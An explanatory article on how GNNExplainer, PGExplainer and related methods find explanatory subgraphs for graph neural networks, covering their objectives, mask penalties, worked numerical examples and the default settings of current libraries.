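# How GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and the environment-based explainer OPEN find explanatory subgraphs for graph neural networks

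## Graph neural networks and explanatory subgraphs

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between them. It predicts a label for a node, an edge or the whole graph. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges, and a GNN might predict whether the molecule is toxic. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and a GNN might predict a paper's topic. Like other neural networks, a GNN does not give human-readable reasons for its predictions. An explainer is a separate procedure that takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and returns the small part of the graph that the prediction appears to depend on.

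The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes how Wong and colleagues extracted explanatory substructures from GNNs that predict antibiotic activity and used them to find a new structural class of compounds that worked against resistant bacteria in mice.

GNNExplainer (2019), PGExplainer (2020) and OPEN (2025) all return subgraphs as explanations. They differ in the quantity they optimise, what they sample at random, and how much computation an explanation takes. The question is whether the newer methods return subgraphs that are more faithful to the network, and how much computation they need to do so.

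### Message passing

A GNN computes in layers. Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features, which for an atom might encode the element. Every layer then replaces each node's numbers with new ones, in three steps that Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, write as follows for a node i and its neighbours j:

1. Message: m_ij = MSG(h_i, h_j, r_ij), where h_i and h_j are the two nodes' numbers from the previous layer and r_ij is the relation between them, such as the type of bond.
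2. Aggregate: M_i = AGG of all the messages m_ij from i's neighbours, for instance their sum or average.
3. Update: the new h_i = UPDATE(M_i, old h_i).

In a trained network these functions contain learned weights, but a simple example without weights shows how information travels. Four nodes form a chain, A–B–C–D, and each holds one number. The message is the neighbour's number, the aggregate is the sum of the messages a node receives, and the update adds that sum to the node's own number.

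| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After layer 2 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 10 |

If D's starting number changes from 5 to 100, A still holds 2 after two layers, because D's number reaches C in the first layer and B in the second. A third layer would carry it to A, which would then hold 9 in the original chain and 104 in the altered one.

The same reasoning applies to any graph. After one layer, a node's numbers depend on itself and its direct neighbours, and each further layer extends the reach by one edge. In an L-layer network, the prediction at a node therefore depends only on the node's L-hop neighbourhood, which is the set of nodes at most L edges away. These networks usually have two or three layers. Ying and colleagues call this region the node's computation graph. Their method relies on the fact that it contains everything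 the network uses for the prediction, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the graph.

To classify a whole graph, the network also pools the numbers it has computed for each node after the last layer, typically by taking their average or maximum, and classifies the result. Pooling includes every node, so the computation graph is the whole input graph.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanatory subgraph, written G_S, is a small part of a graph that an explainer presents as the basis of a prediction. It is taken from a node's computation graph when the prediction is about that node, and from the whole graph when the prediction is about the whole graph. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng et al., 2020), which introduced PGExplainer, writes the input as the sum of G_S and the remainder. GNNExplainer also selects a few node features, while PGExplainer deals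 only with structure.

Explanations of node predictions tend to be connected, because an edge with no path to the target node cannot carry a message to it. An explanation of a whole-graph prediction may consist of scattered pieces, because pooling removes the need for a path to one target node. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping the largest connected piece when a chemist expects a single functional group.

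The standard example in the field is mutagenicity, a chemical's tendency to cause genetic mutations, though researchers differ on exactly which subgraph explains it. For a network trained to tell mutagenic molecules from harmless ones, Luo and colleagues present the nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens (NO2), as the explanation for the mutagens. Ying and colleagues also include the carbon ring and the amino group (NH2). In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that the nitro group together with the neighbouring aromatic ring was a strong indicator for their network, and that scoring atoms one by one missed this joint effect.

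Chemistry can't settle whether an explanation is correct, because the explanation is of the network's prediction, and the network can be wrong. *Recent Advances of DprE1 Inhibitors against Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, a review of candidate tuberculosis drugs, reports on a family of nitro compounds that all tested positive in the Ames test, the standard bacterial test for mutagenicity. When chemists added a methyl group next to the nitro group, the new compounds tested negative. A network that had learned "nitro means mutagenic" would misclassify them, and the correct explanation of its mistake would still be the nitro group.

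GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and OPEN are post-hoc explainers, which explain a model after it has been trained. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from interpretability, which they define as designing a model whose structure people can follow from the start, such as a decision tree. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) uses an interpretable graph model that computes its output as a sum, so the terms of the sum are the importance scores and nobody has to estimate them. A post-hoc explainer works on existing networks without changing them, but its output is a hypothesis about the network that needs testing.

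GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and OPEN are all post-hoc methods that explain single predictions. This is the usual approach, according to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026); methods that look for rules valid across all inputs are rarer and face a harder problem.

### Sufficient and necessary subgraphs

A prediction can "rest on" a subgraph in two senses. Φ(G) denotes the label that the network Φ predicts for graph G.

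- G_S is sufficient if the network makes the same prediction from G_S alone: Φ(G_S) = Φ(G).
- G_S is necessary if the prediction changes once G_S is gone: Φ(G − G_S) ≠ Φ(G).

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, show that sufficient and necessary subgraphs can differ greatly. Their example is a molecule known to be mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. A search for a sufficient subgraph returns the nitrobenzene plus some edges from other carbon rings, since including those edges doesn't change the prediction. Even the whole graph is sufficient for its own prediction, though it explains nothing. A search for a necessary subgraph returns only three edges. Removing them breaks up the nitrobenzene and flips the prediction, but on their own they leave out most of what makes the molecule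 mutagenic.

Definitions therefore also require explanations to be small. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) defines a factual explanation as the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction, and a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the graph that alters it. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021), which finds counterfactual explanations only by deleting edges, changed most of the predictions it tried to change on three datasets, removing fewer than three edges on average.

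Even the smallest sufficient subgraph may not be necessary. Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" whenever a molecule contains at least one nitro group, and take a molecule with two. Either group is sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary, because the other remains when one is removed. The molecule therefore has two equally good smallest sufficient subgraphs, and an explainer that returns only one of them gives a correct explanation but omits half of the relevant structure.

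Tan and colleagues classify GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as methods that look for sufficient subgraphs, since both maximise the mutual information between subgraph and prediction, which in practice favours subgraphs that preserve the prediction. They designed their own method, CF², to look for subgraphs that are both sufficient and necessary. The difference matters when comparing explainers, because a method built to find sufficient subgraphs may do poorly on a test of necessity even when it does what it was designed to do.

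A subgraph also cannot show how an absent edge affects a prediction. Villia and colleagues give the example of a network that uses a graph of known drug interactions to predict that drugs A and B are safe together. The prediction might change to "risky" if the graph also contained an interaction between A and a third drug, C. This is the useful fact for a patient who already takes C, and only an explainer that can add edges would find it.

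### Too many subgraphs to try

A graph usually has too many subgraphs to run the network on every one and keep the smallest that meets the definition. Each edge is either in or out, so M edges give 2^M subsets, which is 8 for three edges and 1,048,576 for twenty. Twenty is an ordinary size, since the molecules in one version of MUTAG, the usual mutagenicity dataset, average 19.79 bonds. At an assumed thousand network runs per second, testing every subset would take about 17 minutes for a graph with 20 edges, almost 19 hours for one with 26, and about 35 years for one with 40.

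Limiting the size of the subgraph helps when the graph is small. A graph with twenty edges has only 21,699 non-empty subsets of five edges or fewer. But a computation graph with 200 edges, which is quite possible in a social or citation network, has more than 2.5 billion subsets of exactly five edges.

Testing the edges one at a time fails when edges act together, though it takes only M runs. In the molecule with two nitro groups, deleting any single edge leaves the prediction unchanged, so every edge would score zero. Ying and colleagues similarly point out that an edge may matter only when another path forms a cycle with it, which no sum of separate edge scores captures.

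Cleverer exact algorithms face a theoretical barrier. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for ordinary neural networks with the common ReLU activation, finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs while holding the others at baseline values is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. Getting close to the smallest size is also hard in this sense. That result concerns neural networks in general, but *SliceGX* (2025) similarly shows that its version of the explanation problem for graphs is NP-hard, although checking whether a given subgraph qualifies is quick. Practical explainers return a good subgraph with no guarantee that it is the best.

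SubgraphX, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), either keeps or removes each node and searches selectively among the resulting subgraphs. It starts from the whole graph and prunes nodes step by step, using Monte Carlo tree search to spend more effort on the branches that have scored well so far. It considers only connected subgraphs and scores each by an estimate of its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much the subgraph adds, on average, to the prediction when combined with different sets of nearby nodes. In that paper's test on molecules of about 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule, compared with 16.2 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer (after 362 seconds of training), but removing its subgraphs changed the predictions by 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and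 0.18 for PGExplainer. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses SubgraphX to find the subgraph that supports a prediction before altering the graph.

The other way is to relax the choice by giving each edge a number between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it. The network then runs on the graph with its messages scaled by those numbers. For a graph with twenty edges, this replaces about a million candidate subgraphs with twenty adjustable numbers. The network's output varies smoothly with the numbers, so gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can adjust them all together over a few hundred runs or so. Each number can serve as a weight or as the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. If it is a probability, the explainer can also draw random samples from it.

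Relaxation also has a drawback. As Li and colleagues point out, an edge with weight 0.5 is neither in the subgraph nor out of it, so the user has to pick a threshold and discard every edge below it. The network's output on the trimmed graph may differ from its output on the weighted one.

GNNExplainer uses the simplest form of relaxation, fitting a new set of edge weights, called a soft mask, to each prediction it explains. PGExplainer trains one small network on many predictions to assign each edge a probability. It learns from randomly drawn edge weights and can then explain new graphs without refitting. OPEN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, first sorts the training graphs into inferred groups called environments. It then samples whole subgraphs in each environment and learns node and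 edge probabilities by comparing the graph neural network's predictions on these subgraphs with its predictions on the full graphs.

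## What the explainers optimise: mutual information and its substitutes

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both score a subgraph by what the network predicts when given only that subgraph. Both papers derive the score from mutual information, but in practice both methods minimise a cross-entropy. This substitution changes which subgraphs count as good explanations.

### Entropy and mutual information

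Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a network gives each class c a probability p_c, the entropy is H = −Σ p_c log p_c, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. With two classes, entropy ranges from zero, when the network gives one class a probability of 100%, to 0.693 nats, when it gives each class 50%.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph that maximises

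MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

where Y is the network's prediction and H(Y | G = G_S) is the entropy of that prediction when the input is limited to G_S. Luo and colleagues adopt the same objective for PGExplainer. H(Y) depends only on the trained network and the original graph, so the choice of subgraph cannot change it. Maximising the expression therefore means minimising H(Y | G = G_S), or in other words finding the subgraph on which the network is most certain.

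The expression above differs from textbook mutual information because it uses the conditional entropy for one particular subgraph. The textbook quantity averages that entropy over the whole distribution of subgraphs and is never negative. The expression above can be negative. If the network gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) on the full graph and (0.6, 0.4) on the subgraph, its value is 0.325 − 0.673 = −0.348 nats.

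Both papers then treat G_S as random and average the entropy over possible subgraphs, which looks closer to the textbook definition, but they still hold H(Y) fixed. The average is lowest when all the probability is on the single subgraph with the least entropy. G_S is then constant, so its textbook mutual information with any other variable is zero.

### From entropy to cross-entropy

Ying and colleagues write that the subgraph with the least uncertainty in effect maximises the probability of the predicted label. That does not follow, because entropy is the same whichever class is the likely one. Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" for a molecule with a probability of 0.6, and an explainer has to choose between subgraphs A and B:

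| Input to the network | P(mutagenic) | P(harmless) | Entropy | Cross-entropy with the label "mutagenic" | Cross-entropy with the full graph's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| Subgraph A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 2.996 | 1.818 |
| Subgraph B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0.778 |

Minimising entropy selects A, from which the network predicts "harmless" with near certainty, so A does not explain why the network predicted "mutagenic" for the whole molecule.

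Cross-entropy avoids this by comparing the prediction with a target. For target probabilities p and predicted probabilities q, it is −Σ p_c log q_c, which is small only when q gives high probability to the classes that are likely under p. GNNExplainer's target is a single label, usually the one the network predicted, so the formula becomes −log P(label | G_S), and B scores much better. Ying and colleagues also let users choose a different label to find out what would lead the network to a desired class.

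PGExplainer's target is the network's full output distribution on the original graph. B again has the lower loss, 0.778 against 1.818, but the two methods' losses can rank subgraphs differently. They do so for B and a subgraph C that reproduces the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 exactly. GNNExplainer's loss is lower for B (0.223) than for C (0.511), because the network gives its label a higher probability on B. PGExplainer's loss is lower for C (0.673) than for B (0.778), because cross-entropy with a fixed target is lowest when the prediction equals the target. GNNExplainer can therefore favour a subgraph that raises the label's probability above its value on the original graph, while PGExplainer's loss penalises that increase.

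Both papers present the cross-entropy partly as a way to make computation efficient. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that it also fixes a flaw in the original objective. They analyse the textbook version of that objective, which measures information across a whole population of graphs. Under this version, the explainer should return subgraphs that carry as little information as possible about the input graph and as much as possible about its label. They prove that for any task in which the graph determines the label, an explainer can be optimal under this objective while its output reveals nothing about the graph except the label.

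Such an explainer could use subgraphs as a code for the labels, returning a carbon–carbon bond for every mutagenic molecule and a carbon–hydrogen bond for every harmless one. The bond would then reveal the label with certainty, though neither bond has anything to do with mutagenicity. Cross-entropy rules this out because the network itself has to make the prediction from the subgraph. The carbon–carbon bond alone scores well only if the network classifies it as mutagenic.

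The repair relies on the network making accurate predictions on fragments. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) argues that these predictions are unreliable when the fragments differ from the network's training graphs.

### Why the loss needs penalties

Cross-entropy alone does little to favour smaller subgraphs. The full graph always minimises PGExplainer's loss because it reproduces the target exactly, but it is a trivial explanation that doesn't show the user which part mattered.

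GNNExplainer's loss is a little different, as we can see from B's score, which is lower than the full graph's. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) works out the optimum for the simplest case, a network with one linear layer and two classes. There each neighbour adds a positive or negative amount to the score for the predicted label, and the best subgraph keeps every edge that raises this score and drops every edge that lowers it. If all the edges raise the score, the best subgraph is again the whole computation graph. Even when some do not, the subgraph includes edges that raise the score by a negligible amount.

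A size penalty removes those edges. It adds α to the loss for each unit of edge weight, so an edge stays only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than the penalty it adds. In the following example, three edges contribute +3, +0.1 and −1 to the score, and the probability of the label is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The penalty is 0.005 per edge, a value He, Rafiey and colleagues used in one of their experiments.

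| Edges kept | Score | P(label) | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy plus size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +0.1 and −1 | 2.1 | 0.891 | 0.1155 | 0.1305 |
| +3 and +0.1 | 3.1 | 0.957 | 0.0441 | 0.0541 |
| +3 only | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.0486 | 0.0536 |

Without the penalty the best choice keeps the +0.1 edge. With the penalty the best choice is the +3 edge alone.

The size penalty cannot make the mask decisive, though. It charges the same for ten edges with a weight of 0.1 as for one edge with a weight of 1, and ten faint edges are hard to read as a subgraph. Both methods therefore add an entropy penalty on the mask. This is a separate quantity from the entropy of the prediction: it treats each edge weight ω as if it were the probability of a coin flip and adds −ω log ω − (1 − ω) log(1 − ω). An edge at 0.5 contributes 0.693, an edge at 0.9 contributes 0.325, and an edge at 0 or 1 contributes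 nothing. With ω_e as the weight of edge e, the full loss is

cross-entropy + α · (sum of all ω_e) + β · (average mask entropy)

and *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026), which applies GNNExplainer to particle physics, still describes it with the same three parts.

He, Rafiey and colleagues analysed how the entropy penalty acts during optimisation. Edge weights start at 0.5 on average, where the penalty has zero slope and so no effect. The cross-entropy and the size penalty determine whether an edge's weight first rises or falls, and the entropy penalty then pushes it further in the same direction. As long as the other two terms keep pushing the weight that way, the entropy penalty only speeds up the change.

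Luo and colleagues set PGExplainer's penalty weights α and β to 0.05 and 1. When they varied these weights on synthetic graphs with known answers, the method did well on most datasets without any penalties. The exception was BA-Community, where the entropy penalty was important.

A size penalty can also be too strong. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, studied networks that learn to select an explanatory subgraph and classify it at the same time. On one synthetic dataset, accuracy stayed at about 95–97% under weak penalties, then fell to 93% and finally to 81% as the penalty increased. A post-hoc explainer cannot lower the network's accuracy, because the network is fixed, but an excessive penalty can still remove necessary edges from the explanation.

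A hard limit can replace the penalty. Ying and colleagues include a maximum size for G_S in their objective, which they set to the size of the known answer on synthetic graphs and to 10 on real ones. This requires some idea of the right size in advance. Luo and colleagues suggest a softer limit that applies a penalty only when the total edge weight exceeds a chosen value, though they left it out of their main comparison. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) formulates the problem with a limit on either the number of edges or the information that the subgraph carries about the original graph. An information limit also excludes the full graph, without fixing a number of edges.

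Together, the cross-entropy and the size penalty lead GNNExplainer to discard both edges that count against a prediction and edges that are irrelevant to it. He, Rafiey and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours in a graph whose nodes are mostly grey. When the network labelled a node "red", GNNExplainer gave a weight of about zero to edges to blue neighbours, because they raise the cross-entropy, and to edges to grey neighbours, because they add to the size penalty without lowering the cross-entropy. A user therefore cannot tell the opposing edges from the irrelevant ones. Running GNNExplainer again with "blue" as the chosen label brings out the opposing edges.

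### What the objective leaves out

Luo and colleagues motivate their objective partly by arguing that an edge belongs in the explanation if deleting it dramatically changes the prediction. Ying and colleagues make a similar argument for nodes and edges. But both losses use the network's prediction from G_S and not its prediction from the rest of the graph, so they reward sufficiency but not necessity.

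For example, suppose that for the molecule with two nitro groups, the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 when at least one group is present and 0.05 when neither is. Keeping one group gives the same cross-entropy with the label, 0.051, as keeping both, so the size penalty favours keeping just one, even though neither group is individually necessary.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra et al., 2025) proves a general version for networks that select their own explanatory subgraph and train on similar losses. If such a network is perfectly accurate and its edge weights are all 0 or 1, the loss is minimal exactly when every explanation is the smallest subgraph that preserves the label. For the rule "the graph contains at least one edge", any single edge is such a subgraph, and in a graph with several edges its necessity is zero.

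The same analysis partly defends sufficiency. When the label depends only on whether some pattern is present, the smallest sufficient subgraph stays sufficient no matter how much of the original graph is added back. That subgraph is therefore enough for a user who wants one valid reason for a positive prediction.

The omission matters for other purposes. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024) examined explanations of similarity scores between nodes, comparing the effects of keeping and discarding the edges that an explanation marked as important. The two effects hardly overlapped for explanations based on gradients, but this was not true of explanations based on mutual information. Similarity is a continuous score with no label to preserve, so this is a harder setting than the one GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were designed for.

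Tan and colleagues' method, CF², is one of two proposals that add necessity to the objective. It runs the network on both the subgraph and the remainder of the graph. The survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) gives CF²'s two measures of strength as P(label | G_S) for sufficiency and −P(label | remainder) for necessity. Sufficiency is 0.95 whether the subgraph contains one nitro group or both, but necessity is higher with both (−0.05) than with one (−0.95).

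CF² balances the two measures with weights that the user has to set. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, replace this trade-off with a single quantity: the probability that the network predicts the label when the explanation is in place and would not predict it otherwise. They cannot compute this joint probability directly, so their method, NSEG, maximises a lower bound on it:

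max{0, P(label with the explanation) + P(another label without it) − 1}

If "without it" means running the network on the remainder, the bound is 0.95 + 0.05 − 1 = 0 for one nitro group and 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90 for both. NSEG in fact samples many alternatives to the explanation, whereas CF² tries only one. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, NSEG's explanations were the most necessary and sufficient of those compared, though that is also the quantity NSEG optimises.

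Necessity conflicts with small size. Azzolin and colleagues show that an explanation has some necessity only if it overlaps with every minimal reason for the prediction. Under the rule "at least one edge", each edge is a minimal reason by itself, so the only necessary explanation of a graph with 20 edges is all 20 of them, which is the trivial answer the size penalty is meant to exclude.

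## GNNExplainer: a soft mask fitted to one prediction

GNNExplainer fits a separate soft mask to each prediction it explains. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts the mask's edge weights so that the network predicts the label with high probability from as little total edge weight as possible.

### The algorithm

Ying and colleagues describe the procedure mainly for a node's label. It works the same way for a whole graph.

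1. Extract the computation graph. Its adjacency matrix A_c has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 everywhere else.
2. Give each edge a free parameter M, which can be any real number and starts at a random value.
3. Pass each parameter through the sigmoid function, σ(M) = 1/(1 + e^(−M)), to get a weight between 0 and 1. A parameter of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12.
4. Multiply the adjacency matrix by the weights, entry by entry. The result is A_c ⊙ σ(M), where ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Zeros stay zero, so the mask can weaken edges but never add one.
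5. Run the frozen network on the weighted graph and compute the loss, which is the cross-entropy with the label plus the penalties on size and mask entropy.
6. Move each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 3. Ying and colleagues repeat this 100 to 300 times.
7. Discard the edges with low weights. The rest is G_S.

In the chain A–B–C–D from the introduction to message passing, the nodes start at 1, 0, 0 and 5, and in each layer every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. If each neighbour's number is first multiplied by the weight of the connecting edge, B's number after two layers is 2·w_AB + 5·w_BC·w_CD. This equals 7 when all the weights are 1, as before, and drops to 2.5 if only w_CD falls to 0.1. D's number crosses two edges to reach B, so their weights are multiplied, and the benefit of raising one depends on the value of the other.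 Gradient descent accounts for this because it adjusts all the weights together.

### The average graph and the sampled subgraphs

Ying and colleagues derive this procedure from a distribution over subgraphs. Each edge is present independently with its own probability ω, so a subgraph's probability is the product of ω for every edge it keeps and 1 − ω for every edge it drops. Their stated aim is to minimise the average loss over subgraphs drawn from this distribution. Computing that average exactly would require running the network on every possible subgraph, and estimating it would require drawing subgraphs at random.

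GNNExplainer replaces the random subgraph with its average, a weighted graph where each edge's weight equals its probability, and runs the network on that one graph without sampling any subgraphs. The derivation starts from E[loss(G_S)], the expected loss over subgraphs, but the method minimises loss(E[G_S]), the loss on the expected subgraph.

To connect the two quantities, the paper assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and applies Jensen's inequality. Under this inequality, a convex function of an average is never greater than the average of the function: f(E[X]) ≤ E[f(X)]. The loss on the average graph is therefore a lower bound on the expected loss over samples. The paper calls it an upper bound, which reverses the inequality. Minimizing the loss on the average graph therefore doesn't provide the guarantee of a low expected loss that minimizing an upper bound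 would.

A network with two edges shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a node has two incoming edges, a and b, and the network gives its label the probability

P = σ(9.19(w_a + w_b − 0.5))

The network outputs a probability of 0.99 with either edge alone and 0.01 with both edges absent. If both edges have a weight of 0.5, the weights add up to 1, so the network outputs 0.99, just as it does with one edge fully present. The soft mask's loss is then 0.010.

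If we treat the same weights as probabilities and draw subgraphs, a quarter of the subgraphs contain neither edge and have a loss of 4.605. Half contain one edge and have a loss of 0.010, and a quarter contain both and have a loss of almost zero. The expected loss is 1.156, more than a hundred times the soft mask's loss.

| w_a | w_b | Soft mask's loss | Expected loss over sampled subgraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
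| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 1.156 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.744 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.228 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The cross-entropy on the average graph does not favor the last row over the first. The entropy penalty on the mask does, because it averages 0.693 per edge in the first row and zero in the last. When every weight is 0 or 1, only one subgraph is possible and the two losses are equal. The penalty therefore makes the mask readable and also makes the loss the method computes match the one in the derivation, provided the weights get close enough to 0 or 1.

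The two-edge loss is convex, but Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the losses of real networks are not. The loss on the average graph can then be higher or lower than the expected loss. In the chain, A's number travels to B in the first layer and back to A in the second. If one weight w covers the edge in both directions, A ends up with 1 + w². At w = 0.5, the average graph gives A the number 1.25, while sampled graphs give it 2 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. If the label's probability is the sigmoid of A's number, the loss is 0.252 on the average graph but averages 0.220 over the samples.

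Ying and colleagues defend minimising the average-graph loss on empirical grounds. They found that doing so with penalties often led to a local minimum with a high-quality explanation.

### Evidence on the size of the gap

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, analysed the same substitution in networks with built-in explanations. Unlike a post-hoc explainer, such a network learns to weight the edges and classify the weighted graph at the same time. They proved that when the network is linear and has more than one layer, its prediction on the average graph cannot in general equal its average prediction over sampled subgraphs. With two layers, a message can cross the same edge twice, which puts w² into the number at A, and the average of w² is not in general the square of the average of w. This problem doesn't arise with one layer,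 because no weight is multiplied by itself.

They then measured the gap in GSAT, a leading network of this type, with one to five layers. The gap was smallest with one layer and grew as they added more. They tested it on molecules from Mutag and synthetic graphs from BA-2Motifs. Each BA-2Motifs graph contains one of two planted patterns.

Chen and colleagues also tested how strongly GSAT's predictions depend on its explanations. They replaced the learned edge weights with random ones and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. A small change means the network relies little on its explanation. GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as those of a version that averaged its predictions over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs.

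The proposed alternative, GMT-sam, trains on sampled subgraphs. On a dataset with deliberately misleading patterns, it scored 85.5 for ranking the correct edges above the others, compared with 74.5 for GSAT. On this scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But with 100 samples, a pass through the BA-2Motifs training data took GMT-sam 6.25 seconds, compared with 0.70 for GSAT.

The mathematical problem also applies to GNNExplainer, which feeds an average graph to a network that usually has several layers. However, the sizes measured on GSAT do not carry over. GSAT trains on weighted graphs throughout, whereas the network that GNNExplainer explains has typically been trained only on whole edges and may respond to fractional edges in ways it was not trained to.

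### The feature mask

GNNExplainer can also identify which node features matter. It fits a second mask, F, with one weight per feature, and applies the same weights to every node in the explanation.

Multiplying the features by F can't hide a feature whose value is zero, even when that value matters to the prediction. Suppose a network approves a loan because the applicant has had no late payments. Zero times any weight is still zero, so the mask weight on late payments doesn't affect the prediction. The size penalty then drives that weight down, and the explanation omits the feature that decided the outcome.

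Ying and colleagues therefore replace hidden features with random values:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

X_S holds the original features of the nodes in the subgraph, and Z holds values drawn at random from each feature's values in the data. A weight of 1 keeps the original value, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the random one. If the original number of late payments is 0, the random draw is 4 and the weight is 0.25, the network receives 4 + (0 − 4) × 0.25 = 3. The network becomes less likely to approve the loan, so the loss rises and gradient descent increases the feature's weight. The paper also limits the number of features in the explanation, to five in all its experiments.

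GNNExplainer samples feature values, not subgraphs. Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, object that it draws these values, Z, only once, before optimising the mask, so a different draw can produce a different explanation. The original paper describes drawing them during the optimisation, which would make the explanation depend less on any single draw. Li and Saúde propose a test that takes less computation and needs no feature mask. It replaces a feature with many random values and measures the average fall in the probability of the correct class, which requires only extra runs of the network.

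### What current libraries run

Most users run GNNExplainer from a software library, and the library versions differ from the paper. The implementations in PyTorch Geometric (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*) and the Deep Graph Library (DGL) run the network on the weighted graph at every step, without sampling subgraphs or feature values.

| | Ying and colleagues | PyTorch Geometric (default) | DGL (default) |
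|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation steps | 100–300 | 100 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Size penalty per unit of edge weight | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Value of a fully hidden feature | Random draw | 0 | 0 |
| Output | Connected subgraph | Edge and feature weights | Edge and feature weights |

Both libraries multiply the features by the mask, which brings back the late-payments problem. A feature whose value is zero can't get a high weight, however much the network relies on it. Other implementations let the user choose. Oracle's `GnnExplainer` class has a setting for averaging the loss over feature values, and DIG, a library for research on graph networks, leaves the feature mask off by default.

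The libraries also find the computation graph in different ways. DGL extracts the neighbourhood of the explained node before fitting the mask. PyTorch Geometric runs the network on whatever graph the user supplies and, after the first step, excludes edges whose gradient is exactly zero.

The number of steps limits how close the mask's weights can get to 0 or 1. Both libraries use Adam, a version of gradient descent that moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. A hundred steps at 0.01 move a parameter by about 1, so a weight that starts at 0.5 ends between about 0.27 and 0.73. The feature weights printed in the node example of DGL's documentation fit this estimate. They lie between 0.26 and 0.30, so even the features being suppressed kept more than a quarter of their value. The learning rate in Ying and colleagues' paper would allow less movement, since 300 steps at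 0.001 would take a weight from 0.5 to about 0.57 at most. With settings like these, the weights mainly rank the edges, and they can stay in the range where the average graph and the sampled subgraphs yield different predictions.

### How the starting weights affect the result

The parameters start at random values around zero, with a standard deviation of √(2/N) in both libraries, where N is the number of nodes. The starting weights therefore vary more in small graphs. Most lie between 0.46 and 0.54 with 100 nodes, and between 0.31 and 0.69 with three.

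This can decide which edges the explanation contains. In the two-edge example, with the libraries' default penalties, suppose the weights start at 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b. The cross-entropy pushes both weights up only slightly, because the network already gives the label a probability of 0.99. The entropy penalty is stronger and pushes each weight towards the nearer end of the range. After 100 steps the weights are about 0.2 and 0.8, and with enough steps only edge b would remain. Starting at 0.6 and 0.4 leaves only edge a, and starting at 0.6 and 0.6 leaves both. The loss including penalties is about 0.010 with both edges and 0.015 with one, so two of these three starts lead to a worse local minimum.

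An irrelevant edge's weight can also rise because of where it starts. The libraries sum the size penalty over all edges but average the entropy penalty. For an edge with no influence on the prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to its weight is therefore 0.005 − M/E, where E is the number of edges. If M starts above 0.005·E, the slope is negative and the weight rises only because of its starting value. Nearly half of the irrelevant edges would start above this threshold in a graph with 12 edges and four nodes, but almost none would in a graph with 200 edges and 100 nodes. He, Rafiey and colleagues' finding that the entropy penalty only amplifies the other terms applies to an edge whose weight starts at exactly 0.5.

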